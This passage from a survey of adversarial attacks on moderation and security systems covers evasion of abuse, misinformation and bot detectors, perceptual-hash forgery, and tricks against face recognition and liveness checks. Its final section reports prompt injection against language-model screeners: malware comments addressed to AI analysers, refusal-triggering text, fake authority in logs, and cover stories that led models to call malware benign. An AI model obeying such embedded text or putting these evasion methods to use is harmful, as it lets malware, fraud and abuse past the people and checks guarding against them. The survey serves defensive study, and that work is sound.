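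The refinements matter less than the basic design. Chai and colleagues upgraded an existing method with the same five models and its own way of generating variants, and it reached about 82% on the unseen attack. They describe a single attacked test set for all the systems compared, so the attacks were probably not adapted to ARHOCD. A platform would have to generate several rewordings and run five classifiers for every post.

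### False news

Misinformation is harder to classify than abuse because the harm depends on whether a statement is true, and most detectors cannot check that. Instead, they learn the style of the false articles in their training data, which might use more capital letters, more emotion and fewer named sources. A writer can then present a false claim about a vaccine in the style of a news agency, with a sober headline and an invented spokesman. This removes the cues the detector relies on, and may also make readers more likely to believe the claim. As Cresci, Petrocchi and colleagues note in *Adversarial machine learning for protecting against online manipulation* (2021), people found propaganda written by Grover, a 2019 news-writing model, more credible than human-written propaganda.

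Some detectors also use the comments under an article, since readers often point out a hoax. Anybody can add a comment, so the attacker doesn't need to control the article. Cresci and colleagues describe an attack called MALCOM that generates relevant, well-written comments to mislead such detectors. In their illustration, a single fake comment makes a detector label a true article as false. Attackers can also use fake comments to protect a hoax.

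*Verifying the Robustness of Automatic Credibility Assessment* (2023) introduced BODEGA, a benchmark for comparing attacks of this kind. It covers propaganda in single sentences, claims paired with evidence, rumours in Twitter threads, and highly partisan news articles. BODEGA scores each attack from 0 to 1 on whether it flipped the verdict, how similar the altered text is to the original in meaning, and how similar it is in spelling. It multiplies the three scores, so an attack that doesn't change the verdict scores zero.

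The BODEGA score favours small edits because it multiplies by similarity of spelling. Suppose that a few typos flip a verdict, and the altered text scores 0.8 for similarity of meaning and 0.95 for spelling, for a total of 0.76. A complete rewrite in news-agency style might score 0.9 for meaning but only 0.3 for spelling, because it shares so few letters with the original, for a total of 0.27. The rewrite may still be the better attack for a real propagandist, so low BODEGA scores for rewriting don't show that it is harmless.

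A 2024 research competition used the same score and added a set of COVID-19 misinformation. *OpenFact at CheckThat! 2024* (2024) describes one entry, which combined several attack methods. *Attacking Misinformation Detection Using Adversarial Examples Generated by Language Models* (2024) tested rewriting by language models on BODEGA, against classifiers ranging from an older recurrent network to Google's 7-billion-parameter Gemma. Success rates for this type of attack vary widely. Chai and colleagues cite an earlier rate of 15.7% against BERT, but in their own rumour tests, TREPAT, which also uses a language model to rephrase text, reached 43.6% against BERT.

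### Accounts that pass for people

Social bots are software-run accounts that pose as people. The first ones, around 2010, were easy to recognise from their profiles. According to Cresci and colleagues, features that seemed to identify more sophisticated bots stopped working soon after researchers proposed them. Feng and colleagues describe how bot operators adapted to each kind of data that detectors used. Operators changed the profiles of their bots to evade detectors that relied on profile data. When detectors began analysing posts, operators diluted their propaganda by reposting genuine material, and when detectors began using network data, operators had their bots follow and unfollow accounts strategically.

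Cresci and colleagues also describe experiments in which researchers used a program to evolve bots. The program kept the sequences of actions that detectors were most likely to misclassify as human, varied them and tested them again.

Feng and colleagues had language models redesign existing bots. The models rewrote posts in four ways:

- following a plain instruction to sound like a genuine user
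- imitating similar posts by real people
- revising repeatedly in response to the score from a separate bot classifier
- first summarising how human and bot posts differ, then rewriting to match the human ones

The models also suggested accounts for the bot to follow or unfollow. These changes lowered the performance of existing detectors by up to 29.6%. Detectors built on language models were less affected. But even without an attack, the best of these classified only 77% of accounts correctly in the newer and larger of the two datasets, so an ordinary bot already had a fair chance of escaping detection. ChatGPT and the other models in this experiment are long out of date.

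In August 2026, Orenstein and Birman repeated the rewriting attacks against detectors made from small open models. They used 1,000 bots and 1,000 genuine Twitter users, and added a method that tells the rewriting model to pay attention to topic and sentiment. The table gives the percentage accuracy of two detectors, averaged over three rewriting models.

| How the posts were rewritten | Llama-3-8B | Gemma-7B |
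|---|---|---|
| No rewriting | 90.8 | 89.3 |
| Plain instruction | 81.0 | 63.8 |
| Imitating real users | 89.3 | 63.5 |
| Guided by topic and sentiment | 82.5 | 57.4 |
| Guided by a bot classifier | 85.7 | 57.3 |

These accuracy figures understate the attack's effect because half of the accounts belong to people, and the attacker doesn't alter those. If Gemma classified the human accounts as before, the fall in its accuracy from 89% to 57% means that the share of bots it caught fell from 86.5% to about 23%.

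Llama looks much more robust, but it also wrongly flagged 17.7% of the genuine users before any attack, compared with 8% for Gemma. A detector that readily labels accounts as bots will still catch many disguised ones. When Orenstein and Birman retested both detectors about six months later without an attack, Llama lost 6 points and Gemma lost 10, so small differences in the table may mean little.

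Warning the detector that posts might have been rewritten, with or without examples, raised Llama's accuracy under the plain-instruction attack to at most 85% and did not improve Gemma's. Combining several models kept accuracy at about 86% under attack but flagged about 13% of genuine users. The 48% drop reported in the paper's abstract comes from prompt injection, not from rewriting.

### Misleading a detector through the neighbours

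Many bot detectors use a graph neural network, which judges an account partly by the accounts it is connected to. Bots often follow one another, so the company an account keeps is useful evidence. Yang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *RoBCtrl*, give the general form of the calculation:

*h*ᵥ⁽ˡ⁾ = σ(*h*ᵥ⁽ˡ⁻¹⁾ ⊕ AGG(*h*ᵤ⁽ˡ⁻¹⁾))

Here *h*ᵥ is the list of numbers that describes account *v*, and *l* is the round number. AGG combines the descriptions of all the account's neighbours *u*, for instance by averaging them. ⊕ joins the result to the account's own description, and σ is the network's activation function. After two rounds, an account's description also depends on its neighbours' neighbours.

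Suppose a simplified detector gives equal weight to an account's own suspicion score and the average score of its neighbours, and acts on accounts whose combined score is above 0.7. A bot scores 0.9 and has four bot neighbours that each score 0.8, so its combined score is 0.85. It then follows 12 ordinary users who each score 0.1. The neighbours' average drops to about 0.28 and the bot's combined score to about 0.59, even though its posts haven't changed. If the detector also counts followers as neighbours, bots can raise a real person's score by following them.

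*My Brother Helps Me* (2023) describes an attack that hides a bot by connecting it to just one new account. The attack first works out which numerical description of the new account would best hide the bot, then finds account attributes that match that description. The detector flagged neither account.

Much research on attacking graph networks assumes that the attacker can see the whole network and change any link in it. Yang and colleagues object that a bot operator controls only a few accounts, doesn't know the detector and risks suspension with every attempt. Their attack works within those limits. It generates new bot profiles by slightly altering existing ones, sorts the bots by influence and by how many links each can make, and uses reinforcement learning to decide which users each group should connect to. They report that it made graph-based detectors perform worse. They tested it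 on research datasets, so no real users could ignore, block or report the bots.

### Matching known images

A platform can detect copies of images that moderators have already identified as abusive by comparing each upload with a list of known images, without using a model to judge the content again. An exact comparison would fail if someone resized the image, so platforms use a perceptual hash, a short string of bits that stays nearly the same when an image changes slightly. Two images match if their hashes differ in fewer than a set number of bits.

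Suppose a hash has 64 bits and the platform accepts up to 10 differences. If saving a known image at lower quality changes 4 bits, the copy still matches. But if someone alters the image so that 14 bits change while people see no difference, the platform misses the match. If someone alters a harmless picture until its hash comes within 10 bits of a listed one, the platform falsely matches it. In 2021 researchers produced both errors with NeuralHash, which Apple had designed to find known images of child abuse among its customers' photos.

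A missed match lets a victim's picture circulate again. A forged match can put an innocent person under suspicion of a serious crime, and large numbers of them could overwhelm reviewers with false alarms. Allowing more bits to differ reduces missed matches but makes forgery easier. A human reviewer will recognise most forged matches at once, so review before any report or suspension protects the accused. It doesn't help victims of missed matches, because reviewers see only the pictures that the system flags.

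### Who bears the errors

When a disguised threat gets past moderation, the person it was meant for reads it, and deleting it an hour later doesn't undo that. Users are left to report what moderation misses. Every text in EvoHarmBench was included because a user had come across it and reported it.

A platform can respond by lowering its threshold, but it will then remove more posts by people who have done nothing wrong, and some groups will be affected more than others. *Not Judging a User by Their Cover* (2020) explains why early versions of Perspective wrongly flagged comments that mentioned race, religion or gender. Most of the training comments containing such words were toxic, and people had mostly labelled them correctly, but the model learned to treat the words themselves as signs of toxicity. A gay man who mentions his husband may then score higher than someone who writes the same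 sentence about a wife, and a lower threshold will remove his post first. Piedras, Rosenblatt and Wilkins (2023), in *Critical Perspectives*, still found troubling weaknesses in a later version of the model and warned of unequal harm from tools already in use.

Defences against evasion can add to this burden. A filter that treats odd spelling as evasion is likely to catch people who write in dialect, mix languages or are still learning one. Hostile groups can also use the moderation system against a speaker by reporting harmless posts in large numbers.

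Most of the research doesn't measure false alarms. Jian and colleagues say that EvoHarmBench doesn't test how often moderators block harmless posts, so it can't show how many more a stricter moderator would block. Where researchers do report false alarms, the rates can be high. Orenstein and Birman's combined bot detector flags about 13% of genuine users and, going by its accuracy, catches about 85% of bots. On a platform with a million accounts, of which 5% are bots, it would flag about 42,500 bots and 123,500 genuine users, so nearly three out of four flagged accounts would belong to real people.

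## Deceiving face recognition, identity checks and cameras

Banks and benefits offices that never meet their customers often ask them to photograph an identity card and take a selfie, and software compares the two faces. Police forces and shops use similar software on people who have made no claim about who they are. Some people in front of these cameras want to pass for somebody else, while others want to avoid being recognised.

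### How software compares faces

The software first finds the face in the picture, crops it and turns it upright. A neural network then converts it into an embedding, a list of numbers that stands for the face. Training makes embeddings of the same person similar and those of different people dissimilar. To compare two embeddings *a* and *b*, many systems use the cosine similarity:

*s*(*a*, *b*) = Σ *a*ᵢ*b*ᵢ / (‖*a*‖ · ‖*b*‖)

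Here ‖*a*‖ is the length of *a*. The system accepts the two pictures as the same person if *s* passes a threshold.

Suppose an embedding has three numbers instead of several hundred, and the threshold is 0.70. The photograph on a customer's identity card has the embedding (0.8, 0.6, 0). All the embeddings in this example have length 1, so the similarity between two of them is the sum of the products of their corresponding numbers.

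| New picture | Embedding | Similarity | Same person? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The customer | (0.6, 0.8, 0) | 0.96 | Yes |
| A thief | (0, 0.6, 0.8) | 0.36 | No |
| The thief in patterned glasses | (0.48, 0.6, 0.64) | 0.74 | Yes |
| The customer in other patterned glasses | (0, 0.8, 0.6) | 0.48 | No |

The third row shows impersonation and the fourth shows dodging. A threshold of 0.80 would stop this thief, but it would also reject more honest customers whose selfies are dark or blurred.

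Verification compares one selfie with one card, while identification compares a face with everybody on a list, so false matches add up. If strangers' faces match once in every 100,000 comparisons, a search of a million faces produces about ten wrong names. Operators of large searches therefore need a stricter threshold, which helps people trying to avoid recognition because their similarity score doesn't have to fall as far.

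### Three kinds of deception

A match does not prove that the person is present, since a thief can hold up a photograph. Many systems therefore add a liveness check, which may ask the user to nod or blink, or may look for signs of a flat picture or a mask.

| Attack | What the attacker does | What fails |
|---|---|---|
| Presentation | Shows the camera a picture or mask of the victim | The liveness check |
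| Injection | Feeds in a forged video in place of the camera's | Trust in the camera, then the liveness check |
| Computed pattern | Wears colours or shapes that an algorithm has chosen | The network that computes the embedding |

In the first two attacks, the face comparison works correctly because the picture does look like the victim, so a more robust network would not help. In an attack that uses a computed pattern, a live person stands in front of a real camera and the network gets the face wrong.

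Injection is possible because many apps take pictures on the user's phone and verify them on a trusted server. *Understanding the (In)Security of Cross-side Face Verification Systems in Mobile Apps* (Zhang, Ye and colleagues, 2023) describes such systems. Even if the server is secure, the person being checked owns the phone and may be able to change the pictures it sends.

### Glasses that cost 22 cents

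The best-known computed pattern comes from *Accessorize to a Crime* (2016). Sharif, Bhagavatula and colleagues printed coloured spectacle frames on glossy paper, for about $0.22 a pair, and stuck them to real spectacles. The attack was white-box and used the model's gradient to choose the colours.

Attacks on digital images don't survive this process unaided. When the researchers altered whole faces digitally, they needed to change the average pixel by only 1.7 units. Printing and scanning a pattern introduced an average error of 22.9 units, more than 13 times as much. They therefore looked for frame colours *r* that minimise

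Σ *L*(*x* + *r*, *t*) + κ₁ · *TV*(*r*) + κ₂ · *NPS*(*r*)

The loss *L* is low when the network identifies the wearer as the target *t*. Summing it over many photographs *x* of the wearer keeps the pattern from depending on one pose. The search also shifted and tilted the frames slightly at each step. *TV* penalises differences between neighbouring pixels, because cameras blur sharp changes. *NPS* penalises colours that the printer cannot produce. The constants κ₁ and κ₂ weight these two penalties.

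Three of the researchers wore the resulting frames to test them against two networks, one trained to recognise 10 people and the other 143. In all but one case, they avoided recognition in at least 97% of their pictures. The exception was a man who had worn glasses in the smaller network's training photographs. He never avoided recognition by that network until he wore larger frames, which worked 80% of the time. The table gives the success rates for impersonation, in per cent.

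| Wearer and target | People known to the network | Most probable name counts | With a minimum probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| White man as Milla Jovovich | 10 | 87.9 | 48.5 |
| South Asian woman as a male colleague | 10 | 88.0 | 75.0 |
| Middle Eastern man as Clive Owen | 10 | 16.1 | 0 |
| White man as John Malkovich | 143 | 100 | 100 |
| South Asian woman as Colin Powell | 143 | 16.2 | 0 |
| Middle Eastern man as Carson Daly | 143 | 100 | 100 |

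A threshold stopped the weaker impersonations but not the strongest. It would not stop dodging, because a dodger succeeds when the system finds no match. The wearers also stood at a fixed distance, in a room without outside windows, and kept a neutral expression, which is more like being filmed at a door than on a street.

### Patterns on bodies and masks

A surveillance system may have to detect a person before it can look for a face. In 2019, researchers at KU Leuven in Belgium printed a colourful square that could hide the person carrying it from YOLOv2, an object detector that was popular then but is now long obsolete. They chose the square's colours to lower the detector's score for the presence of an object.

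Printed patterns can also transfer to commercial systems. MITRE ATLAS, a public collection of attacks on AI systems, describes a 2020 exercise in which MITRE's own testers deceived a commercial face identification service. Using an ordinary account, they learned from the service's responses which people it could identify. They then trained a substitute model on open data, optimised a patch to work under varied conditions and printed it. The patch caused the service to return the wrong identity that the testers had chosen.

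In 2021 the Chinese company RealAI told a reporter that glasses made from a single photograph of the owner had unlocked 19 smartphones in 15 minutes. *人脸识别破解术”成黑产业,护“脸”亟须查缺补漏* (Lan, 2021) adds that the same team got past more than ten financial and government apps. These are RealAI's own claims, and the phones are old, but the claims concern real products, unlike the experiment on the network that recognised ten people.

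Researchers have since made the patterns look more ordinary and accounted for more outdoor conditions. *Face De-Identification*, a survey published in July 2026, describes glasses designed by a network trained on real ones, and stickers computed to allow for bending and changes of light. It finds that flat accessories are easier for anti-spoofing checks to detect than three-dimensional masks, and less effective against commercial systems. In physical tests, attackers wearing the masks evaded four commercial anti-spoofing services, two mobile systems and two access-control systems. The survey gathers earlier experiments, so these results do not cover every product on sale in late 2026.

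The newest black-box attacks need less knowledge of the target. *Real-World Transferable Adversarial Attack on Face-Recognition Systems* (2025) introduces GaP, a method that builds a patch by querying a model and keeping the changes that help. People wearing the printed patch evaded recognition, but this test used the same model the patch was designed against. *Adversarial Camouflage* (2026) notes that recent physical attacks often still require special equipment or a new computation for each wearer. These requirements are a greater obstacle for a large group of people seeking privacy than for a single burglar.

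### Forged video

Face-swapping software has made the injection attack easier, because the forger can nod or blink on request while the software shows the victim's face doing it. In December 2025 MITRE ATLAS published a scenario from testers at iProov, a company that sells identity checks. *MITRE flags deepfake KYC threat using face-swap tools* (Mitchell, 2025) reports that the testers used widely available software to feed face-swapped video into a mobile app's sign-up process for new customers. The video passed the liveness checks in a test environment, and the testers completed verification under a false identity.

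iProov (2025) calls this a critical vulnerability that exposes users worldwide. The company has an interest in saying so, and one successful demonstration cannot show how often the attack would work against other products. It does show that passing a test with photographs and masks is not enough. Mobile ID World's *MITRE ATLAS Adds iProov Camera-Injection Scenario Targeting Mobile KYC* explains that the attacker skips the physical camera and replaces its live feed in software. A liveness check that looks for the edge of a paper mask will not find one in a video that never involved paper. Buyers are starting to ask for separate tests of injection, and InsiderPH's *New EU benchmark targets AI threats to KYC systems* names the European specification CEN 18099 as the emerging standard.

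### A wig in California

Between October 2020 and December 2021, a New Jersey man filed at least 180 false unemployment claims in California under other people's names. California relied on the company ID.me to verify claimants. According to MITRE ATLAS, he obtained fake driving licences that combined stolen personal details with photographs of himself in wigs. He then took selfies in the same wigs, and ID.me's software matched them to the licences.

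The U.S. Attorney's Office, Eastern District of California's *New Jersey Man Sentenced to 6.75 Years in Prison* states that he sought over $7.5 million, that the state approved dozens of his claims, and that actual losses were at least $3.4 million. His prison sentence also covers a separate fraud involving pandemic business loans. The announcement mentions only "false information" submitted to ID.me, but earlier court papers mention the wig. InsuranceNewsNet's *Zookeeper, Chauffeur Among 78 Phony IDs Used By Man In Benefits Scam* quotes an affidavit saying he looked the same in at least 78 claims, whatever the age or sex of the person whose identity he was using.

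This was forgery and involved almost no adversarial machine learning. The face comparison was correct every time, because the man on the licence was the man in the selfie, but the check on the licence failed. Comparing each new selfie with those of earlier claimants could have exposed the repetition, but that would turn verification into a search of all claimants' faces, and such searches produce false matches. ID.me eventually identified him in an internal investigation and referred the case to federal investigators.

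### Animated photographs in Shanghai

The Shanghai case came closer to an attack on a model. A gang needed to register shell companies to issue false tax invoices, and the government platform required a face check. Lan reports that members bought high-definition portraits and identity details for 30 yuan each, then used an app to make the portraits nod, blink and open their mouths. A modified phone sent this video to the platform in place of live camera footage, and the platform accepted it.

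MITRE ATLAS puts the proceeds at $77 million, and a MITRE fact sheet (2023) reports losses of over $77 million "through an adversarial attack". Both overstate what the prosecutors said. In Lan's report, 500 million yuan is the total value written on the false invoices, including tax. *Chinese government-run facial recognition system hacked by tax fraudsters*, in the South China Morning Post, converts this to $76.2 million and also describes it as the invoices' value. The gang's earnings from selling the invoices and the treasury's losses would be different sums, probably much smaller.

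"Adversarial attack" is also a loose description of this case. MITRE ATLAS files it under evasion because the gang deliberately deceived an automated check, but they did so by forging a video and tampering with a phone, without computing a pattern or searching for a weakness in the network. RealAI's product manager drew the same distinction at the time, telling Lan that most face-recognition fraud used fakes aimed at liveness checks, while attacks on the algorithm itself were only beginning to emerge. The courts treated the offence as a misuse of personal data. Yuan (2021), in *虹口检察院通报侵犯公民个人信息犯罪新类型案件*, reports from a prosecutors' briefing that those involved were held criminally liable for infringing citizens' personal information, and that they had used the same method to help other people get past payment and security apps.

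A network hardened against computed patterns would have stopped neither fraud. This fits the argument in *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (Raff, Benaroch and Farris, 2023) that changes around the model are often a better investment. The paper's simplest calculation assumes that all errors cost the same and that the robust model defeats every attack. If an ordinary model is 95% accurate and 1% of its decisions involve an attack, a robust one is worth having only if it is at least 94.05% accurate, before counting the extra cost of training it.

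### When the attacker is the person being watched

The attackers described so far have been thieves, but Albert, Penney and colleagues (2020) argue in *Politics of Adversarial Machine Learning* against assuming that attackers are always criminals. A face recognition system cannot tell whether a masked person is a protester or a bank robber, and security researchers call both attackers. Making the system harder to deceive therefore helps whoever operates it, which may be a government that wants to identify dissidents.

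Their argument also covers attacks other than disguises. Some attacks reveal whether a particular photograph was in a model's training data, and a person might need that evidence to sue the company that took it. Others extract information from a lending model, which may be the only way to find out whether it discriminates by race. Defending against these attacks protects the operator from outside scrutiny as well as from theft.

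Albert and colleagues also describe how an arms race could leave people worse off. Protesters cover their faces, and the state buys software that recognises covered faces. The protesters turn to patterned clothing and then to printed glasses, and the state switches to identifying people by their irises or the way they walk. The last step is a prediction, and the researchers admit that the scenario may sound far-fetched. They want vendors to investigate customers' human rights records, refuse to sell to some customers, and not harden systems for use against peaceful protest. They concede that voluntary rules have not worked well against abusive spyware.

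People who work in fraud prevention reply that weak systems have victims too. The Californian claims used the names, birth dates and Social Security numbers of real people, and took money meant for the unemployed. Taylor (2024), in *Taylor Testimony*, told a committee of the US House of Representatives that states that adopted identity checks early, such as Arizona and California, reported notable decreases in fraud. EDD's *Strengthening Security and Access with Smarter Identity Verification* (2026), from California's unemployment agency, still defends automated checks, arguing that they free staff for claims that need closer review. The evidence that identity checks greatly reduce fraud is thin. Taylor also notes that 60% of states did not complete the required reports on fraudulent payments early in the pandemic, so comparisons over time rely on poor records. Police can make a similar case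 for cameras that find violent suspects, who have as much reason as dissidents to wear the glasses.

The two sides conflict less than they seem to, because different defences affect different people. Checking that a licence is genuine, or that a video came from a real camera, would hinder both of the documented frauds without affecting a protester in the street. Hardening the network against worn patterns could also affect protesters, because a benefits office and a secret police force can use the same network. Albert and colleagues' objection is strongest against this kind of hardening, which is also the defence the fraud cases support least. Consent separates the two uses less cleanly, because a person who needs unemployment benefit to pay the rent is not really free to refuse the selfie.

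### Cloaked photographs

People who want to avoid face searches without wearing anything odd can try altering their photographs. Al-Maliki, Qayyum and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Machine Learning for Social Good*, count such uses among the field's benefits and treat attacks as neutral tools. The best-known tool for altering photographs of faces is Fawkes, which Shan and colleagues at the University of Chicago released in 2020.

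Fawkes makes small, hard-to-see changes to a person's photographs before they go online. These changes move the embedding towards somebody else's. A company that collects the pictures then stores a false description of the face, so the method is closer to poisoning than to evasion. In the earlier example, suppose the altered photographs give the customer a stored embedding of (0, 0.6, 0.8). An ordinary picture of the customer, at (0.6, 0.8, 0), has a similarity of 0.48 to it, so the search fails. Shan and colleagues reported protection rates above 95%.

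The protection depends on which model processes the photographs. In 2021 Radiya-Dixit and colleagues showed that a company can keep the pictures and wait, because newer models recognised people despite the cloaks, even though they were not designed to counter Fawkes. A company that does not want to wait can run the public tool on its own photographs and use adversarial training to make its model ignore the changes. Fawkes could be updated in response, but users cannot recloak photographs that a face-search company has already downloaded, and a single model that recognises the people in them is enough to undo the protection.

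## Hidden instructions aimed at language models that screen content

Padded malware and cloaked photographs work by changing the numbers that a model computes from them. When a model processes an object as text, an attacker can also use prompt injection, which means adding text intended to manipulate the model. This text may instruct the model to pass the file, claim that a supervisor has already cleared it, or contain something so alarming that the model refuses to continue. Malware authors already use prompt injection against models that examine malware.

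### Where language models do the screening

Security operations centres, the teams that watch over an organisation's systems, receive far more alerts than they can investigate. *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* (2026) describes the first level of triage, where an analyst or a model either closes each alert or escalates it. A closed alert may get no further review, so closing one by mistake can let an attack continue unseen. *Large Language Models for Security Operations Centers* (2025) describes models that look for phishing in emails, web addresses and page code. For suspicious files, *ALIBI* (Choi, Jung and colleagues, 2026) points to VirusTotal's Code Insight, which summarises code in plain language, and Microsoft's Copilot in Defender.

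Social platforms can write their rules in ordinary language and give them to a model along with each post. *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy* (2026) describes GPT-OSS-SafeGuard, an open model that labels content according to whatever policy its operator supplies. The operator can change a rule by editing the policy, without retraining the model.

This convenience creates the weakness, because the model receives its instructions and the content it screens as one sequence. If an email screener has 100 words of instructions from its operator and is given a 300-word email, the model continues all 400 words with a verdict. Special markers show where the operator's part ends, and developers train models to give that part priority. But this is only a learned tendency, so words in the email can still influence the model as the operator's words do. The spam filters of 2005 did not have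 this problem, because a request to let an email through just added a few more word weights to its score.

The wording of the operator's own instructions also affects how well a model screens content. *The System Prompt Is the Attack Surface* (2026) reports that email agents failed more than 97% of phishing tests when researchers deliberately chose valid but harmful instructions for them.

### How this differs from classical evasion

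| | Classical evasion | Hidden instructions |
|---|---|---|
| What the attacker changes | Words, bytes or packets that move the score | Text that the model reads but the program or victim ignores |
| What the attacker must know | The features, the score or verdict, or enough to train a substitute | That a language model probably reads the object, and roughly why |
| How the attacker finds the change | Gradient, repeated queries or transfer | Writes a message, perhaps after trying it on a public chatbot |
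| Reuse | Often a new search for each object | The same message can go into many objects |

An attacker who writes instructions doesn't need gradients, because the attack exploits the model's general ability to follow requests. Gradients can still help the attacker choose the wording.

The problem-space constraints are also easier to meet. A comment in a script never runs, so adding one cannot break the malware. However, the software that extracts text from the file must keep the message, and the message must fall within the part that the model reads. A human analyst who opens the file can also read the message.

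### Malware that addresses the analyst

*Ignore all instructions and read this blog* (Fetterman, 2026) describes 84 malware samples that contain hidden instructions aimed at language models. Talos, Cisco's threat-research group, collected the samples between January 2025 and July 2026. They belong to four families, which Talos calls FRUITSHELL, PLOTSAFE, HOLLOWCLAD and MANTLEMAZE.

FRUITSHELL is a short script that gives an attacker remote control of a computer. It opens with a two-line comment, addressed to AI systems, that describes the script as a harmless piece of arithmetic, though it contains no such arithmetic. Over the next 15 months, Talos found the same comment, word for word, in nine other scripts from at least four actors. None of these scripts was a variant of FRUITSHELL. Copying a comment takes almost no effort, so its spread shows that attackers think it worth trying but does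 not show that it works.

In Talos's tests, the best techniques steered the outcome in the attacker's favour in about 35% of runs. That rate does not transfer to any particular product, because success depends on the model, the operator's instructions and what the product does with the answer. Running the model several times would not necessarily help, because a technique might succeed every time against one model and never against another. The chance of three wrong verdicts in a row would fall to about 4% only if the runs were independent.

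Talos argues that these messages are always detectable because they have to be in plain text for the model to read them. Its toolkit CAIRN relies on this. Fetterman (2026) explains in *Introducing CAIRN* that one of its filters searches for text addressed to AI analysers, using information such as the strings already extracted from a file, so analysts do not have to download or run the malware. Because Talos looks for such text, its 84 samples cannot show how common the practice is among malware in general.

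A detectable message can still be hard to recognise. Software can find every string in a program, but a message that reads like ordinary product documentation will not stand out. On a web page, the attacker can put the message in an image, where a search of the page's text would miss it.

### Text meant to cause a refusal

*GuardBreaker*, published by the security company ESET in September 2026, describes a different approach. UAC-0099, a Russia-aligned group, attacked a target in Ukraine with a script containing a request for help building a nuclear weapon. The request is in a comment, so it has no effect when the script runs. ESET believes the group meant it to trigger the safety rules of a model scanning the code, so that the model would stop before reaching the malicious part.

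ESET also describes attempts in public software packages. Some malicious Python packages had forged system instructions and similarly alarming content before their code. A JavaScript package repeated one phrase tens of thousands of times, apparently to reach the limit on how much text a model can take in at once.

No public report identifies a model or product that GuardBreaker defeated, according to BugsToday's *Russian Malware Is Trying to Attack Your AI Security Analyst* (2026). The script is evidence of what UAC-0099 intended, but not evidence that the attack worked.

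The technique would work best when the software around the model is badly designed. If a mail server blocks a file only when the model answers "malicious", it delivers the file after any other response, including a refusal or a garbled answer. The attacker then doesn't have to convince the model that the file is safe. A refusal doesn't show whether the code is harmless, so the server should hold the file and escalate it.

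However, Bianco (2026), in *Sorry, I can’t help with that*, also from Talos, warns that refusals can slow or halt an automated investigation, and that waiting for a person gives the attacker time. If a model refused 20 files a day and an analyst spent ten minutes on each, the reviews would take a little over three hours. An attacker who used alarming comments to make the model refuse 1,000 harmless files would add about 167 hours of work. It would therefore be better to send refused files to a sandbox or a conventional detector first, and to an analyst only if these cannot determine whether a file is malicious.

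Bianco also wants security teams, rather than model providers, to control the safety rules for this work. That would help with accidental refusals too. Talos tested 66 combinations of models and reasoning settings on security tasks and found that higher reasoning settings sometimes produced weaker or blocked responses.

### Phishing emails and websites

Simple instructions in phishing emails have had little measured effect. In *Phishing Email Detection Using Large Language Models*, Hasan, BusiReddyGari and colleagues (2025) added the same instruction to 1,000 phishing emails. Claude Sonnet 4 missed 1.3% of them, GPT-4o 4.2% and Grok-3 12.3%. Many of these misses may be ordinary errors. The paper gives no separate miss rate for these emails without the instruction, but Grok-3 had already misclassified 12% of the larger set they came from.

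Their second test suggests that an obvious instruction can help models recognise phishing. They took 189 phishing emails that GPT-4o had reworded and tried six instructions in each. Without instructions, the reworded emails got past Claude 12.7% of the time and GPT-4o 4.2%. With them, the rates fell to 2.9% and 1.1%. Only Grok-3 did worse, going from no misses to 1.6%. The comparison assumes that both tests used the same reworded emails, as the description implies.

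Websites offer more places to hide instructions. Koide, Nakano and Chiba (2026), in *Clouding the Mirror*, built 2,000 imitation login pages, each with one of 25 messages in one of eight places, such as a comment or nearly invisible text. All four models they tested recognised the pages as phishing when there was no message. The table shows the percentage of attacks that succeeded under three setups, the third of which is their own defence, InjectDefuser.

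| Model | Short instructions | Detailed instructions | InjectDefuser |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 39.9 | 10.1 | 0.3 |
| Grok 4 Fast | 65.1 | 76.2 | 26.1 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 84.7 | 75.6 | 61.7 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 64.7 | 55.4 | 36.7 |

The most effective messages gave the page an innocent purpose, such as education or research. With short instructions, they succeeded 58.3% of the time against GPT-5 and 97.3% against Grok 4 Fast.

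Part of the gap between the email and website results comes from how the researchers handled unusable responses. Koide and colleagues counted a refusal or malformed answer as a successful attack, while Hasan and colleagues excluded responses from which they could not extract a clear label. The stricter count is more useful for an automated screener, because a missing answer can let an attack through.

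InjectDefuser also helped on real phishing pages, although some attacks still succeeded against each model. Koide and colleagues added messages to 25 phishing sites, and the defence cut the attacks' success rate from 52.0% to 8.9% against GPT-5 and from 77.8% to 48.0% against Llama. They searched for phishing sites already using such messages but found no clear examples.

### False authority and cover stories

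An attacker can give instructions to a language model that reads security logs by putting text in the web addresses they request or the usernames they try, since the logs record both. Pandey and Bhujang (2026) tested this in *Poisoning the Watchtower*, using GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024, and 120 malicious log entries per experiment.

Fake notes attributed to security staff often made the model label a malicious log entry benign, but direct orders to disregard its instructions never did. When the task was to write a summary, the most effective trick was a forged marker that seemed to end the log and give a result. The table shows success rates in per cent.

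| Defence | False authority, when labelling | Forged ending, when summarising | Average of all tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 68 | 96 | 26.6 |
| Log fields marked as untrusted | 15 | 75 | 17.3 |
| Fields marked, suspicious phrases removed | 22 | 27 | 13.2 |
| Fields marked, answers limited to fixed choices | 33 | 38 | 11.8 |

The averages understate the problem because they include two kinds of message that almost never worked. The setup with the best average was not the best against either of the attacks shown. Summaries are particularly risky because a bad one can look normal. The undefended model rarely labelled the event benign, but it left out the attack or played it down, so checking for wrong labels would have missed nearly every failure.

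Choi and colleagues tested newer models by adding text to malware. The text never runs, and it presents the program as part of a genuine security product, for which the suspicious functions would be normal. Gemini 2.5 Pro had originally judged 35 of their Windows samples malicious. It judged 30 of them benign when this text was added, but none when the text gave direct orders instead.

GPT-5.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.7 did not call any of the 35 samples benign, but they rated 25 and 15 of them, respectively, as less than malicious. Some may have had the lower rating before the attack, because Choi and colleagues chose the samples by Gemini's verdicts alone. A lower rating can still help an attacker by moving the file down the analysts' queue.

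The cover story was less effective for Linux malware. It led Gemini to classify 16 of 40 samples as benign and barely affected the other two models. Choi and colleagues think that calling these programs a security product was a poor explanation for them, as many resembled malware for networks of hijacked devices.

### Misleading a moderator's model

On social platforms, attackers can put instructions in their posts, as Orenstein and Birman did to mislead bot detectors. A moderation model may also read comments from human reviewers, and these can mislead it even when the post contains no instruction. In *Whitewashing Hate, Smearing Harmless Content*, Lu, Liu and colleagues (2026) had models judge posts and then reconsider after a false objection from a supposed reviewer.

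On one set of posts, the most damaging kind of objection cut GPT-5.1's accuracy from 84% to 63% and Gemini 2.5's from 85% to 44%. Most of the models were easier to persuade that a harmless post was hateful than that a hateful post was harmless. An attacker could therefore use this method to silence someone as well as to protect abuse.

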